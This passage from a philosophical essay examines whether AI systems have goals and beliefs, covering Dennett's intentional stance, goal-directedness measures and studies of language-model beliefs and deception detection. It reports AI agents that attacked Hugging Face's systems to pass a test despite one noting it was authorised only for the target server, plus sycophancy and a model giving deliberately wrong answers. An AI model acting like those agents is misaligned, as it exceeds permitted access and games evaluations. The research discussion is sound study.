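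Searle and Fodor could agree with all of this, since the device is an artefact. Dennett's next example is harder for them. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you arrange to hibernate until 2401. To protect your capsule, you build a robot that can find energy, avoid danger and form alliances with other robots. It has to make its own plans because you will be asleep. It may start projects that take a century, and another robot may persuade it to give up protecting you. Dennett argued that if the robot's goals are still only derived because you built it for your purposes, then so are ours. He borrowed the biologist Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as survival machines that natural selection has built for their genes, which would make us artefacts too.

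One objection to this step is that the encyclopedia gets its meaning from people who have intentions, but genes have none to pass on. Dennett himself called it an embarrassment that our literal intentionality should come from something merely metaphorical. He answered that natural selection can favour a design for a reason without anything representing that reason. This explains where our capacity for having goals came from, but it doesn't show that the content of our goals still depends on our genes. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) replies to another of Dennett's papers on the subject and identifies four claims he seems to make: that humans lack original intentionality, that they have only the derived kind, that there is no distinction between the two, and that original intentionality does not exist. The paper argues that he establishes none of them for the contents of thoughts. The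 second and third claims also conflict, because humans can't have only the derived kind if there is no distinction.

Dennett's comparison works better against a weaker claim, that nothing built for someone else's purposes could have goals of its own. If natural selection counts as a builder, this claim implies that people have no goals of their own either. A defender of the claim can reply that only conscious designers count, but would then have to explain why a designer's intentions should deprive the robot of goals it could have had if it had evolved.

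The philosopher Fred Dretske took a position between the two sides that suits trained systems better. He thought that an artefact could not have original intentionality when first built, but could acquire it by learning from its surroundings. Fodor objected that this requires an arbitrary line between learning, when a state is still acquiring its meaning, and afterwards, when it can be mistaken. The objection has less force for many AI systems, because developers often stop changing the parameters before they release a model. But Dretske also needed learning to give each state one definite function, and the maze agent's training didn't settle whether the agent was for finding lines or yellow things. Dennett's view allows for this, because he thought that when several interpretations are equally well supported, there is no further fact about which is right.

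Many of an agent's goals do come from people, as the argument that they remain those people's goals assumes. But a goal can come from someone's purpose and still differ from it, as the survival robot's might. Nobody set the CoinRun agent the goal of going right. Its behaviour could be called a malfunction rather than a goal, since the agent fails at what its designers wanted, but nobody could have predicted from that description that it would run through the wall. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a mixed case. They wanted to pass because OpenAI had given them a test, yet one of them wrote that the user had authorised work only on the target server and not on Hugging Face's systems. Since that agent could distinguish OpenAI's purpose from what the agents were doing, it would be odd to say that the attack served OpenAI's goal.

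## Can one test whether a system is best explained by goals?

The assumption that the CoinRun agent wanted to go right predicted what it would do after the researchers moved the coin. But an observer could also have waited until the agent finished and then said that it wanted to press exactly the buttons it had pressed. That explanation fits perfectly, and a similar one would fit a falling stone. More generally, any behaviour maximises some utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is. The triviality objection to explaining behaviour by goals is that if an observer can always find a goal that fits, finding one provides no information about the system.

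Dennett argued against ascribing goals to a lectern because doing so does not help us predict what it will do. Several researchers have tried to turn this argument into a calculation, which has to score a goal higher for predicting behaviour well and lower for being complicated.

### A goal for every behaviour

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, state a precise version of the objection. They imagine an observer who knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The observer can describe the system mechanistically, by positing an internal state that would produce these responses, or can posit a "teleo-environment", which combines an environment the system believes it is in with an event that counts as success there. They allow the observer to ascribe a teleo-environment if no other behaviour would give the system a better chance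 of succeeding at least once.

The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves that for every deterministic system, there is a teleo-environment in which its behaviour is the only optimal one. A deterministic system always responds in the same way to the same history. The observer constructs the environment by supposing that any departure from the system's actual behaviour would make success impossible. For example, the observer could describe a vending machine as believing that it will fail for ever unless it accepts the next quarter. Random behaviour can't be the only optimal behaviour, but the observer can still ascribe to a random system a goal that its actions don't affect, for which every behaviour is optimal.

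Beliefs and goals also depend on each other in this framework. Suppose a system's goal is to succeed at least once. Its first move succeeds with probability 0.9 and leads to room X; otherwise it fails and leads to room Y. The system can't tell the rooms apart. Its next move will succeed if it does A in X or B in Y. It should do B, because its choice matters only if the first move failed, which would put it in Y. An observer who considered only where the system probably is would expect A. To ascribe beliefs and goals consistently, the observer has to update the system's supposed beliefs as if it had not yet succeeded.

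McGregor and colleagues conclude that agents' behaviour need not have any special feature that a test could look for. They treat mechanistic and goal-based descriptions as two explanations of the same behaviour, not as competing hypotheses. They admit that their framework can't yet rank the ascriptions it allows, although they doubt that anyone would find the vending machine's strange belief useful.

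### A robot that turns left

Suppose a robot drives through a maze where every junction offers four moves: left, right, ahead and back. Someone guessing at random gives each move a probability of 0.25. An observer who thinks the robot wants to reach its charger gives the shortest way a probability of 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the other moves. Whenever the robot takes the shortest way, the observer's gain over chance is

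log₂(0.9 / 0.25) ≈ 1.85 bits.

A gain of one bit means the observer gave the actual move twice its probability under random choice. If the robot took the shortest way only nine times out of ten, the average gain would be about 1.37 bits, because wrong predictions lower the average. Explaining the robot's moves by a desire to make exactly those moves would gain nothing, since nobody could have stated that desire beforehand.

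Suppose the shortest route in this maze always goes left. Another observer, who has never heard of the charger, expects the robot to follow the rule "always turn left" and gives each left turn a probability of 0.9. This observer also gains 1.85 bits per choice, so the robot's moves don't favour either description. A penalty for complexity can break the tie. If the goal takes 12 bits to state and the rule takes 5, the penalty favours the rule by 7 bits, or odds of 128 to 1. These lengths are invented, and real ones would depend on the language used to write the descriptions.

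The researchers can do better by building a mirror image of the maze, where the shortest way is always to the right. The two observers' gains, in bits per choice, are then:

| Maze and move | Robot wants the charger | "Always turn left" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original maze, robot turns left | +1.85 | +1.85 |
| Mirrored maze, robot turns right | +1.85 | −2.91 |
| Mirrored maze, robot turns left | −2.91 | +1.85 |

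Each right turn in the mirrored maze favours the goal by about 4.75 bits, so two are enough to overcome the rule's advantage. A defender of rules could change the rule to "left in the first maze, right in the second", but would then need to add a clause for every new maze, whereas the same goal explains the turns in all of them.

### Comparing a goal with chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score a goal by how much better than chance it predicts a system's choices. They call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It doesn't assume that the system is perfectly competent. For each level of success that the system could have, they predict the most random behaviour that would achieve it on average, so as to assume as little as possible. In a single choice, this gives each action a probability proportional to

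exp(β × expected utility of the action),

where β measures how reliably the system pursues the goal. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always chooses the best action. MEG uses the β that predicts the system best:

MEG = average of Σ [log(predicted probability of the action) − log(1 / number of actions)].

The sum covers all the choices the system makes, and the average covers the situations and actions that occur when it acts.

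In one example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8. The average log score of this prediction is −0.50 (using natural logarithms), compared with −0.69 for chance, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese gets the maximum of 0.69 (one bit), and so does a mouse that always runs away from it, because a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change MEG, and a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect.

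MEG avoids the triviality objection by restricting which variables the utility function can depend on. If the function could depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic system would get the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore use other variables, such as the system's position. For the same reason, they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very informative.

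They tried the measure in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid where an agent has to reach a corner without going over a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. The agent's score fell towards zero as it made more of its moves at random. In another experiment, the agent always behaved optimally while the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for this goal fell, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of pursuing it. The score stayed high when an algorithm instead searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's moves. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a goal of reaching only those predicted its moves better than the actual reward did.

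Both experiments worked as intended, but MEG only measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than chance does. In the original maze, a robot built to turn left would get the maximum score for the goal of reaching its charger. MEG also describes behaviour in the situations the system normally meets, and MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a false goal may predict well there and fail elsewhere. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives theoretical limits on how much past behaviour can reveal about behaviour in new situations, assuming that the agent relies on a model of the world.

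### Comparing a goal with a rule

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already proposed a way to compare goals with rules. They describe a device by the output it gives in response to its past inputs and outputs, and an agent by the utility function it tries to maximise. An observer considers many possible devices and many possible agents, gives each a prior weight, and works out how probable the observed behaviour is on average within each group. If the observer starts with equal odds, Bayes' rule gives

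P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agents) / [P(behaviour | agents) + P(behaviour | devices)].

The weights penalize complexity. In the most general version, a description that takes ℓ bits to state gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each additional bit halves the weight.

The researchers tested a simpler version on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible agents each want to reach one of the balloons and usually make the best move towards it. The possible devices react only to what is in front of them and to their own last move, which makes 24 different situations. The observer doesn't know beforehand how the device reacts, so in each situation the predicted probability of a move is

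(times the device has made this move here + 1) / (times it has been here + 4).

A device that always reacts in the same way therefore becomes easier to predict, as the probability of its next reaction rises from 1/4 to 2/5, 3/6 and so on. The table shows the negative natural logarithm of the probability of each path under each description, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
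|---|---:|---:|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon that is 36 away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The direct path favours an agent by odds of more than 900 to 1. The random path gives a 92 per cent probability of a device, even though both descriptions predict it worse than guessing at random among the four moves, which would have scored 138.6. Bayes' rule only compares the descriptions with each other, so it is worth comparing both with chance too.

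Prior weights matter most when a goal and a rule predict the same behaviour in every situation, because observation can't then separate them. Orseau and colleagues mention the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program, which plays well even without searching ahead. A description of how it reacts to the board would be a long list of numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is short. But an observer could turn any goal into a rule by adding a program that works out the best action. The rule would be longer than the goal by at most the length of that program, which limits how far simplicity can favour the goal. If the observer instead penalises devices for computing time but doesn't penalise agents for planning, almost everything may look like an agent. The researchers suggest offsetting this by giving agents smaller weights, and they accept that the resulting probability is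 subjective.

McGregor and colleagues' theorem shows how much depends on these weights. If the list of goals had included following exactly the path the triangle took, an agent would have fitted the triangle's behaviour perfectly, whatever path it took. The general version can still penalise that goal, because the goal takes as long to state as the path itself. This penalty is a reasonable answer to the triviality objection, but it means that behaviour alone never decides whether a system is best explained by goals.

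Orseau and colleagues also left out the design stance. Saying that the triangle is for reaching balloons would predict the direct path as well as saying that it wants to reach them. A high probability of "agent" therefore favours describing the triangle by its purpose over describing it by its reactions, but does not favour the intentional stance over the design stance. To favour the intentional stance, beliefs would also have to help predict what the triangle does, for example if it went to where a balloon used to be.

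### Choosing the candidate goals

A test can only compare the goals that someone has listed. In another of Orseau and colleagues' examples, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned and went to another. An agent with one fixed goal scored 92.1 and a device scored 64.5 (lower is better), so the device was the better explanation. When the researchers allowed the agent to switch goals occasionally, its score improved to 30.3, which made the agent the better explanation. Similarly, the triangle that turned at walls could be described as wanting to avoid them, but this was not one of the four goals.

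Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because many goals fit the same behaviour. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want this piece, any piece, only the protein, or simply to stop being hungry. All these goals predict the same run, and one can always distinguish more of them by adding detail. They also imagine a grid with no cheese, where MEG gives every mouse a score of zero, even one that is desperate for cheese. With two mice, whether one moves towards the cheese may depend on whether it thinks the other is bluffing, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

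The empty grid is less damaging than it sounds, because MacDermott and colleagues say that a low score is a lack of evidence for a goal, not evidence that there is none. Researchers can also answer some of the questions about cheese by experiment, by replacing the piece or removing the protein and seeing what the mouse does. But they can't test every detail, so the result is always relative to the goals they compared. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. One can accept this and still say that the desire for the charger fits the robot better than "always turn left" does, because the mirrored maze could have shown the opposite.

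In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) measure goal-directedness without having to name a goal. They compare how likely a behaviour is to result from picking a reward at random and finding a nearly optimal way to earn it with how likely it is to result from picking a behaviour at random. In small artificial environments, they trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of behaviour apart. The most useful clue was whether the system stayed in place, which reward-seeking systems did less often.

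They also fine-tuned versions of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, calculating the loss from either one random token or all of the tokens. A classifier could tell the versions apart by their internal activity, even on another set of problems. They liken learning from a single token to earning a rare reward, which requires more planning. The classifier detected a difference in training, but this doesn't show that either version was pursuing a goal.

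### Do language models use the abilities they have?

A language model that fails at a task may be unable to do it or may not be trying very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these by comparing each model's performance with what its own abilities should have allowed. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual result − result of random actions) / (result with full use of abilities − result of random actions).

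A score of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, even if it did the task badly, and a score of 0 means it did no better than chance.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure each one as often as it liked, with errors of about 10 per cent. In a separate test, the researchers asked the model only to estimate the height of a block, to find out how well it could measure. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured equally well in the main task. Random pairs of blocks average 15 centimetres. If the simulated towers average 17 centimetres and the model's actual towers average 16.5 (both figures are invented), its score is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. In the other tasks, models had to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, build the towers despite distractions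 and random errors, or do all of this without knowing the heights.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfalls were too small to be certain they were real. Every model made fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. GPT-4o could build specified towers almost perfectly when that was its only task, but did no better than the other models when it also had to plan them.

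The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and the order mostly held in a test of how persistently they rebuilt a falling tower. This is some evidence that the score measures a stable tendency. Gemini 2.0 Flash performed better when told to "really go for it", though still well below its measured ability, and worse when told that its answer didn't matter.

The method assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. If a model also made too little effort in the separate measuring test, the researchers would underestimate its ability and its score would be too high. Conversely, a model that measures well but doesn't recognize that measuring would help with the towers would seem unmotivated when it actually lacks an ability. Everitt and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that they almost always had the right general plan, which makes this second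 error less likely. It is harder to rule out that the models were pursuing another goal. Developers may have trained them to answer briefly, and a model with the goal of finishing quickly would have a good reason to measure each block only once.

The score also doesn't show that goals are the best explanation. A thermostat that always uses its full ability to control the temperature would score 1, though a simple rule describes it just as well. The experiment assumes that the model has been given a goal and measures how fully the model pursues it. The reported scores are out of date, and the researchers left out reasoning models, which often invented the results of their actions.

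### When a model misjudges its surroundings

A system can also fail because it has mistaken beliefs about where it is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such mistakes inside GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. The model received a map of a grid as text and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. It made the best move 97 per cent of the time on 7 by 7 grids, but only 79 per cent on 15 by 15 grids.

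The researchers then reflected and rotated the grids and swapped the start with the goal, much like mirroring the robot's maze. The model did about equally well on the altered grids, which is good evidence that it was not following a rule such as "usually go right". It was less consistent when a grid contained something that looked like a goal. It succeeded every time when it needed a key to open a door. But when the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of its attempts, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Someone who assumed that the model had only the goal in its instructions would not have predicted these detours.

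To check the model's beliefs, the researchers trained a probe to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. The map was rough, but usually placed the model and the goal within about two squares of their true positions. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. The researchers conclude that many failures came from a poor picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. But some of this agreement could be chance, because in open spaces two of the four moves are often equally good. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better overall than the reconstructed one. When the researchers altered the model's activity in a single layer at the positions where the probe had read the map, its moves didn't change, so it may not have been using that information to choose them.

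## Do ascribed beliefs and desires predict what language models do?

Arghal and colleagues looked for a model's beliefs in its internal activity, but an observer who takes the intentional stance doesn't need to look there. People who use language models routinely take this stance. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who decides that Gemini is confused because it thinks the project uses a different software tool, and so names the right tool in the next prompt.

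### Predicting a chatbot's replies

In a 2024 essay in Dennett's memory, Angelou argued that the physical and design stances are of little use in conversation. Describing a language model as a set of graphics cards, or as a network shaped by training, does not help a user decide what to type. Angelou prefers the intentional stance mainly because the best models write text that people can hardly distinguish from human writing.

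A system's resemblance to a person is not the right reason to take the intentional stance toward it. The stance predicts the moves of Dennett's chess computer, which nobody would mistake for a person, and a recording of a human voice doesn't become an agent by sounding human. The design stance can also make useful predictions. McCoy and colleagues used the training objective to predict that GPT-4 would be bad at rare ciphers, which an observer who thought of GPT-4 as a rational agent that understood ciphers would not have expected.

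In a later post, *tools agents and sycophantic things*, Angelou uses both stances, for example to explain sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user whether or not the user is right. From the intentional stance, the chatbot agrees because it recognises the user's opinion and wants to keep the conversation pleasant. From the design stance, it agrees because training rewarded answers that satisfied users. The first explanation gives users a reason to ask questions without revealing an opinion, and developers can use the second to see what to change.

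In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) tried out the intentional stance by asking ChatGPT about the novelist Honoré de Balzac. ChatGPT said that Balzac had married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine. Frankish then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was, and where Sally should go to visit the town where Balzac, her favourite author, was married. ChatGPT replied that he was not in Rome, that the bride was in Berdychiv, and that Sally should go there. Using the design stance, one can predict only that the chatbot will give suitable replies. Frankish argues that to predict what the replies will be, one has to assume that ChatGPT believes Balzac was married in Berdychiv.

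This test is weaker than it looks, because the software gives the model the whole conversation every time it replies. Once "Berdychiv" was in the text, a model that merely kept its text consistent would have continued to mention it. In another of Frankish's trials, ChatGPT said the wedding was in Paris. A better test would put each question in a separate conversation, so the model couldn't rely on its earlier answers.

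### The chat game

Beliefs predict actions only together with desires, but Frankish denies that a chatbot wants to inform, advise or comfort anyone. Dennett's rule is to ascribe the desires a system ought to have, given its needs, and a language model has no needs it could satisfy by informing people.

Frankish compares the chatbot to a chess computer. The simplest desire to ascribe to the computer is a desire to play chess, since it doesn't play for enjoyment or to pass the time. Similarly, he suggests, a chatbot wants only to play the "chat game". In this one-player game, the player receives pieces of text and must answer each one cooperatively by the standards of human conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice described these standards, which require a reply to be informative enough, true or well supported, relevant, and clear. Users can change the rules for a session, for example by asking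 for fiction or verse. On this account, ChatGPT wrote "Berdychiv" because it wanted to play the game and believed this was a good move.

Frankish also considers ascribing to language models a desire to predict the next word, but rejects this as impractical. To predict the Balzac answers, the observer would have to ascribe detailed beliefs about word sequences, and this would amount to taking the design stance.

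Frankish admits that the chat game might explain people equally well if we observed only what they say. We ascribe more desires to people because their talk fits with everything else they do. But AI agents also do more than talk. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days collecting information about a scorer, which we would not predict from a desire to give cooperative replies. By Frankish's standard, an observer should ascribe more desires to such agents than to a chatbot.

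His argument from needs would still count against this, but it is the weaker of the two arguments. The CoinRun agent needed nothing at the right-hand end of a level, yet ascribing to it a desire to go right predicted its behaviour.

The chat game also doesn't fully predict what ordinary chatbots do. A chatbot that flatters its user breaks the rule of truthfulness, so an observer who expected it to follow the rules would predict the wrong answer. The observer could add a desire to please, but would then have to find out whether it is stronger than the desire to follow the rules. Goldstein and Levinstein considered whether language models behave consistently enough for goals to explain what they do, and found the evidence indecisive.

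### How good must the predictions be?

Angelou recommends the intentional stance because it is useful, and remains agnostic about whether language models have minds. Frankish goes further and follows Dennett in holding that a system whose behaviour the stance predicts well really does have beliefs, a view called interpretationism. Goldstein and Lederman (2025) hold that a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if one can predict its actions sufficiently well by assuming that it is rational and has them. Smolin and Wilder (2026) quote this definition in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*.

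Any system that meets this definition has beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, emphasise that it doesn't also have to be conscious or intelligent. They discuss language models that invent a name for something new and use the name to refer to it. This is hard to explain if a model only passes on what people have written, as a photocopier does, but easy to explain if the model has beliefs and intentions.

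*AI Wellbeing* (2025) compares interpretationism with dispositionalism, which identifies a belief with a set of tendencies to behave in certain ways. The closest versions of the two views differ mainly in emphasis, because both depend on how the system would act in many circumstances. On either view, a single conversation about Balzac is therefore not enough evidence to ascribe a belief to the system.

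The phrase "sufficiently well" in the definition is hard to interpret. Accuracy alone seems too weak a standard, because ascribing to a lectern a desire to stay where it is yields true predictions every time. On Frankish's reading of Dennett, the intentional stance must also provide predictive power that the observer could not feasibly get from the other stances. A test of interpretationism therefore has to measure how accurate the predictions are and compare them with predictions made without ascribing beliefs.

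### Treating a belief as a hidden number

Smolin and Wilder carried out the first part of such a test on nine language models. They asked whether one hidden number, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict its answers to many different questions about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- **Kidney disease.** The model reads a profile of a patient from an American health survey, and the unknown fact is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
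- **Werewolf.** In this party game, players try to find out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The model reads what one player could know at some point in a game, and the unknown fact is whether a certain other player is a werewolf.
- **Social science.** The model reads what two groups of people saw in a survey experiment, and the unknown fact is whether the first group's average answer was higher.

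For each case, the researchers gave the model 16 separate prompts. In three, they asked how likely the unknown fact was, requesting a number between 0 and 1, a choice from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or a range of probabilities. In the other 13, they asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. They let the model choose the standard for deciding in one of these, and set it in the other 12 in one of three ways, which Smolin and Wilder call framings. In four prompts, they told the model to act if the probability was at least 33.3, 20, 10 or 5 per cent. In another four, they offered a bet with payoffs that make it worth taking at the same probabilities. In the last four, they described how much worse it would be to miss a true case than to raise a false alarm.

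The hidden number z lies between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no decision, the researchers assume that

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × (log-odds of z),

where the odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p), and log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Each prompt has its own α and β, which the researchers estimate from the model's answers to a training set of cases. Together they determine the degree of belief at which the model switches from "no" to "yes", and β also determines how abruptly it switches. β must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. When a prompt asks for a probability as a number, the researchers assume that the answers vary randomly around z.

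The triviality objection makes these restrictions necessary. If z could relate to the answers in any way, it could just encode them. For example, an observer could write 1 for each "yes" and 0 for each "no", and use the digits as the decimal places of z. This number would reproduce every answer without being a belief about anything.

### A prediction for one patient

One of the profiles describes a 70-year-old man without diabetes, high blood pressure or a history of heart disease. Suppose that a model's degree of belief that he has kidney disease is 0.15. To predict its answer to a kind of prompt that they have not used to fit the equation, Smolin and Wilder use a version in which all the framings share the same α and β:

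log-odds of "yes" = α + β × (log-odds of z − log-odds of the threshold).

The threshold is the probability at which the instructions imply the model should act. If α is zero, "yes" and "no" are equally likely when the belief equals the threshold.

A threshold of 10 per cent has odds of 0.111, and the belief has odds of 0.176, about 1.59 times as high. With β = 2, the odds of "yes" are 1.59² ≈ 2.5, a probability of 72 per cent. The table also shows a model that switches more abruptly. The belief and the values of β are invented.

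| Instruction | Probability of "yes" if β = 2 | Probability of "yes" if β = 10 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Screen him if the probability is at least 10% | 72% | 99% |
| Screen him if the probability is at least 20% | 33% | 3% |

The same belief predicts which bets the model should recommend. A bet that gains 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if he doesn't has an expected value of 0.15 × 9 − 0.85 × 1 = 0.5 points, so the model should recommend it. If the gain is 4 points, the expected value is −0.25 points and the model should advise against it. These bets correspond to the thresholds of 10 and 20 per cent, so the table gives the predictions for them too.

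For each new case, the researchers used Bayes' rule to estimate the unknown degree of belief from some of the model's answers, then predicted the answers they had withheld. In one test they used the three probability reports to predict the 13 decisions, and in another they did the reverse.

### Strong models and weak models

Smolin and Wilder measured success in two ways. The concordance index is how often the prediction correctly orders a pair of cases in which the model gave different answers, so guessing would score 0.5. For the most capable models, it was between 0.8 and 0.95. The other measure, R², is the share of the variation around the average answer to each prompt that the prediction accounts for. For the most capable models, it was between 60 and 90 per cent. Less capable models scored much lower on both.

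The researchers also tested predictions about unfamiliar prompts. They fitted the equation to two of the three framings and predicted the third, did the same with the three domains, or did both at once. For the strongest models, the ranking was still nearly perfect and R² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. For weaker models, the predictions became considerably worse when the framing or the domain changed. Someone who has seen how a strong model screens patients can therefore predict fairly well how it will bet on werewolves, after inferring its beliefs about the players from a few of its answers.

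Researchers can usually find out what a strong model believes by asking it. For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved more than 90 per cent of the concordance above chance that the researchers got from all the other answers. The strongest of three models examined more closely, GPT-5.6 Terra, also switched from "no" to "yes" close to the thresholds in the instructions. The weaker ones, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B, switched at different degrees of belief when the researchers presented the same choice in different ways. For example, models often required a higher probability to recommend a bet, though Smolin and Wilder point out that this could be ordinary caution about betting.

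Strong models scored higher than weak ones, which is evidence that models can fail the test. This matters because critics suspect that the method can fit anything. It is less clear what the low scores mean. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even the weaker models have degrees of belief, because their answers vary with z, though not on a consistent numerical scale. Later they write that the idea of belief may not be useful for early language models. Both statements are compatible with the data, because interpretationism doesn't specify a score at which beliefs begin. The researchers also excluded cases where software could not read all 16 answers, which removed 37 per cent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B but hardly any for the strongest models.

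### What the study did not compare

Smolin and Wilder compared their predictions with chance, with the average answer, and with two more flexible versions of their equation. One version replaced the single hidden number, z, with two numbers, and the other let the answers depend on z in a less regular way. Neither predicted noticeably better, so one number seems to be enough. But Smolin and Wilder did not test any method that predicts answers without ascribing beliefs.

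One such rival would predict the model's answers from the patient's age, blood pressure and other details. This might work well for kidney disease but would be useless for werewolves. A fairer rival would use the same answers as the belief equation. It could predict another "yes" about a case if the model had often answered "yes" about it before.

The form of the equation isn't evidence for beliefs either, because psychologists use the same form to predict whether a pupil will answer an exam question correctly, with the pupil's ability as the hidden number. The thresholds are better evidence. An observer who treats the hidden number as a probability can predict that the model will switch at 10 per cent when a bet pays nine to one, which they couldn't predict just from knowing that some cases get more "yes" answers than others.

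An observer could make even this prediction from the design stance. Every prompt included an instruction to write out the reasoning before answering, and developers train models to follow instructions. The observer could therefore expect a capable model to estimate the probability, work out the threshold and compare the two. A medical calculator built to do this would fit the equation perfectly, and nobody would need to ascribe beliefs to it. Smolin and Wilder say that their method does more than an ordinary statistical predictor because it extends to new domains and framings. That is plausible, but they did not run an ordinary predictor for comparison.

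The study also provides little evidence about desires. Most of the prompts told the model what to aim for, and the researchers measured whether it followed that instruction. Only one decision in each domain left the standard to the model. If a model recommended screening whenever its degree of belief was above 0.15, this would imply that it treated a missed case as 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7 times as bad as an unnecessary test. That would be some evidence about the model's desires, but it would not show what the model would pursue when nobody had given it a task.

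All the questions depended on yes-or-no facts, and the model made each decision in a single step. Smolin and Wilder leave longer tasks to future work. Their results also concern whether a model's answers agree with each other, not whether its beliefs are true, so a model that was consistently wrong about every patient could still get a high score.

### Beliefs that depend on the prompt

People who infer a model's belief from one conversation usually want to predict what it will do in another. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that such predictions are often unreliable because a model's beliefs change with context far more than a person's or an animal's. They studied the problem because researchers want to build deception detectors, and testing one requires examples in which a model clearly says something it doesn't believe.

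In one experiment, Smith and colleagues used a system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation, to tell Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini then said that it was Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it, although convincing evidence could persuade it. Smith and colleagues think the prompt had changed what Gemini believed, though one might call its answer a lie because it normally gives its real name. They doubt that Gemini was merely obeying the prompt, because telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. This comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, since "pretend" also implies that the instruction is temporary.

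Gemini reacted differently to scenarios from MASK, a benchmark designed to measure honesty. One prompt describes the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied that there had been one, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady gaze, as a novelist would. Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, and most of the models found the majority of the MASK scenarios much less plausible than prompts from real users. When the researchers told Gemini that it could stop playing a role, it nearly always gave its real identity again.

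So a description of a situation can work as information or as an invitation to play a part. An observer using the intentional stance can distinguish these because they lead to different predictions. When told to stop acting, a model that believes it is Qwen should keep saying so, while a model that is acting should stop. But the observer has to think of this test and run it. Someone who assumed that the model had the same beliefs in every conversation would have classified both cases as lies.

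Instructions can also be ambiguous in other ways. In an early version of another test, a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that a correct answer would help to make a weapon, and told the model to reply with only one letter. A wrong letter was supposed to show that the model was deceiving the user. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately, which a model that wanted to deceive the user would not have done. Smith and colleagues think it more likely that Gemma wanted both to refuse and to follow the format instruction, though it may have tried to deceive the user and been bad at it.

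They use what they call the intentional triad of beliefs, desires and actions to explain why such cases are hard. An observer who knows two of these can often infer the third. Biologists can usually assume that an animal wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, so its actions provide evidence about its beliefs. With a language model, the observer is often unsure of both the beliefs and the desires, and many combinations of the two fit the same reply.

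People also reveal their beliefs when they act against what they say, but a chatbot can act only by producing more words. This limits what Smolin and Wilder could show. The models in their study made screening "decisions" by answering multiple-choice questions, so the study compared some of a model's statements with others. Smith and colleagues suggest studying agents that can run software, since these have more opportunities to act against what they say.

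The two papers are compatible. Smolin and Wilder varied how they asked about a case but never told a model that it was someone else or gave it a story to act out. Within those limits, the strongest models' beliefs were stable. Smith and colleagues also worked with models from 2025, and a newer model might react differently to the same prompts. Neither paper shows how well a belief inferred from plain questions would predict a model's answers after a prompt like the one about Qwen.

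### Model, conversation or character?

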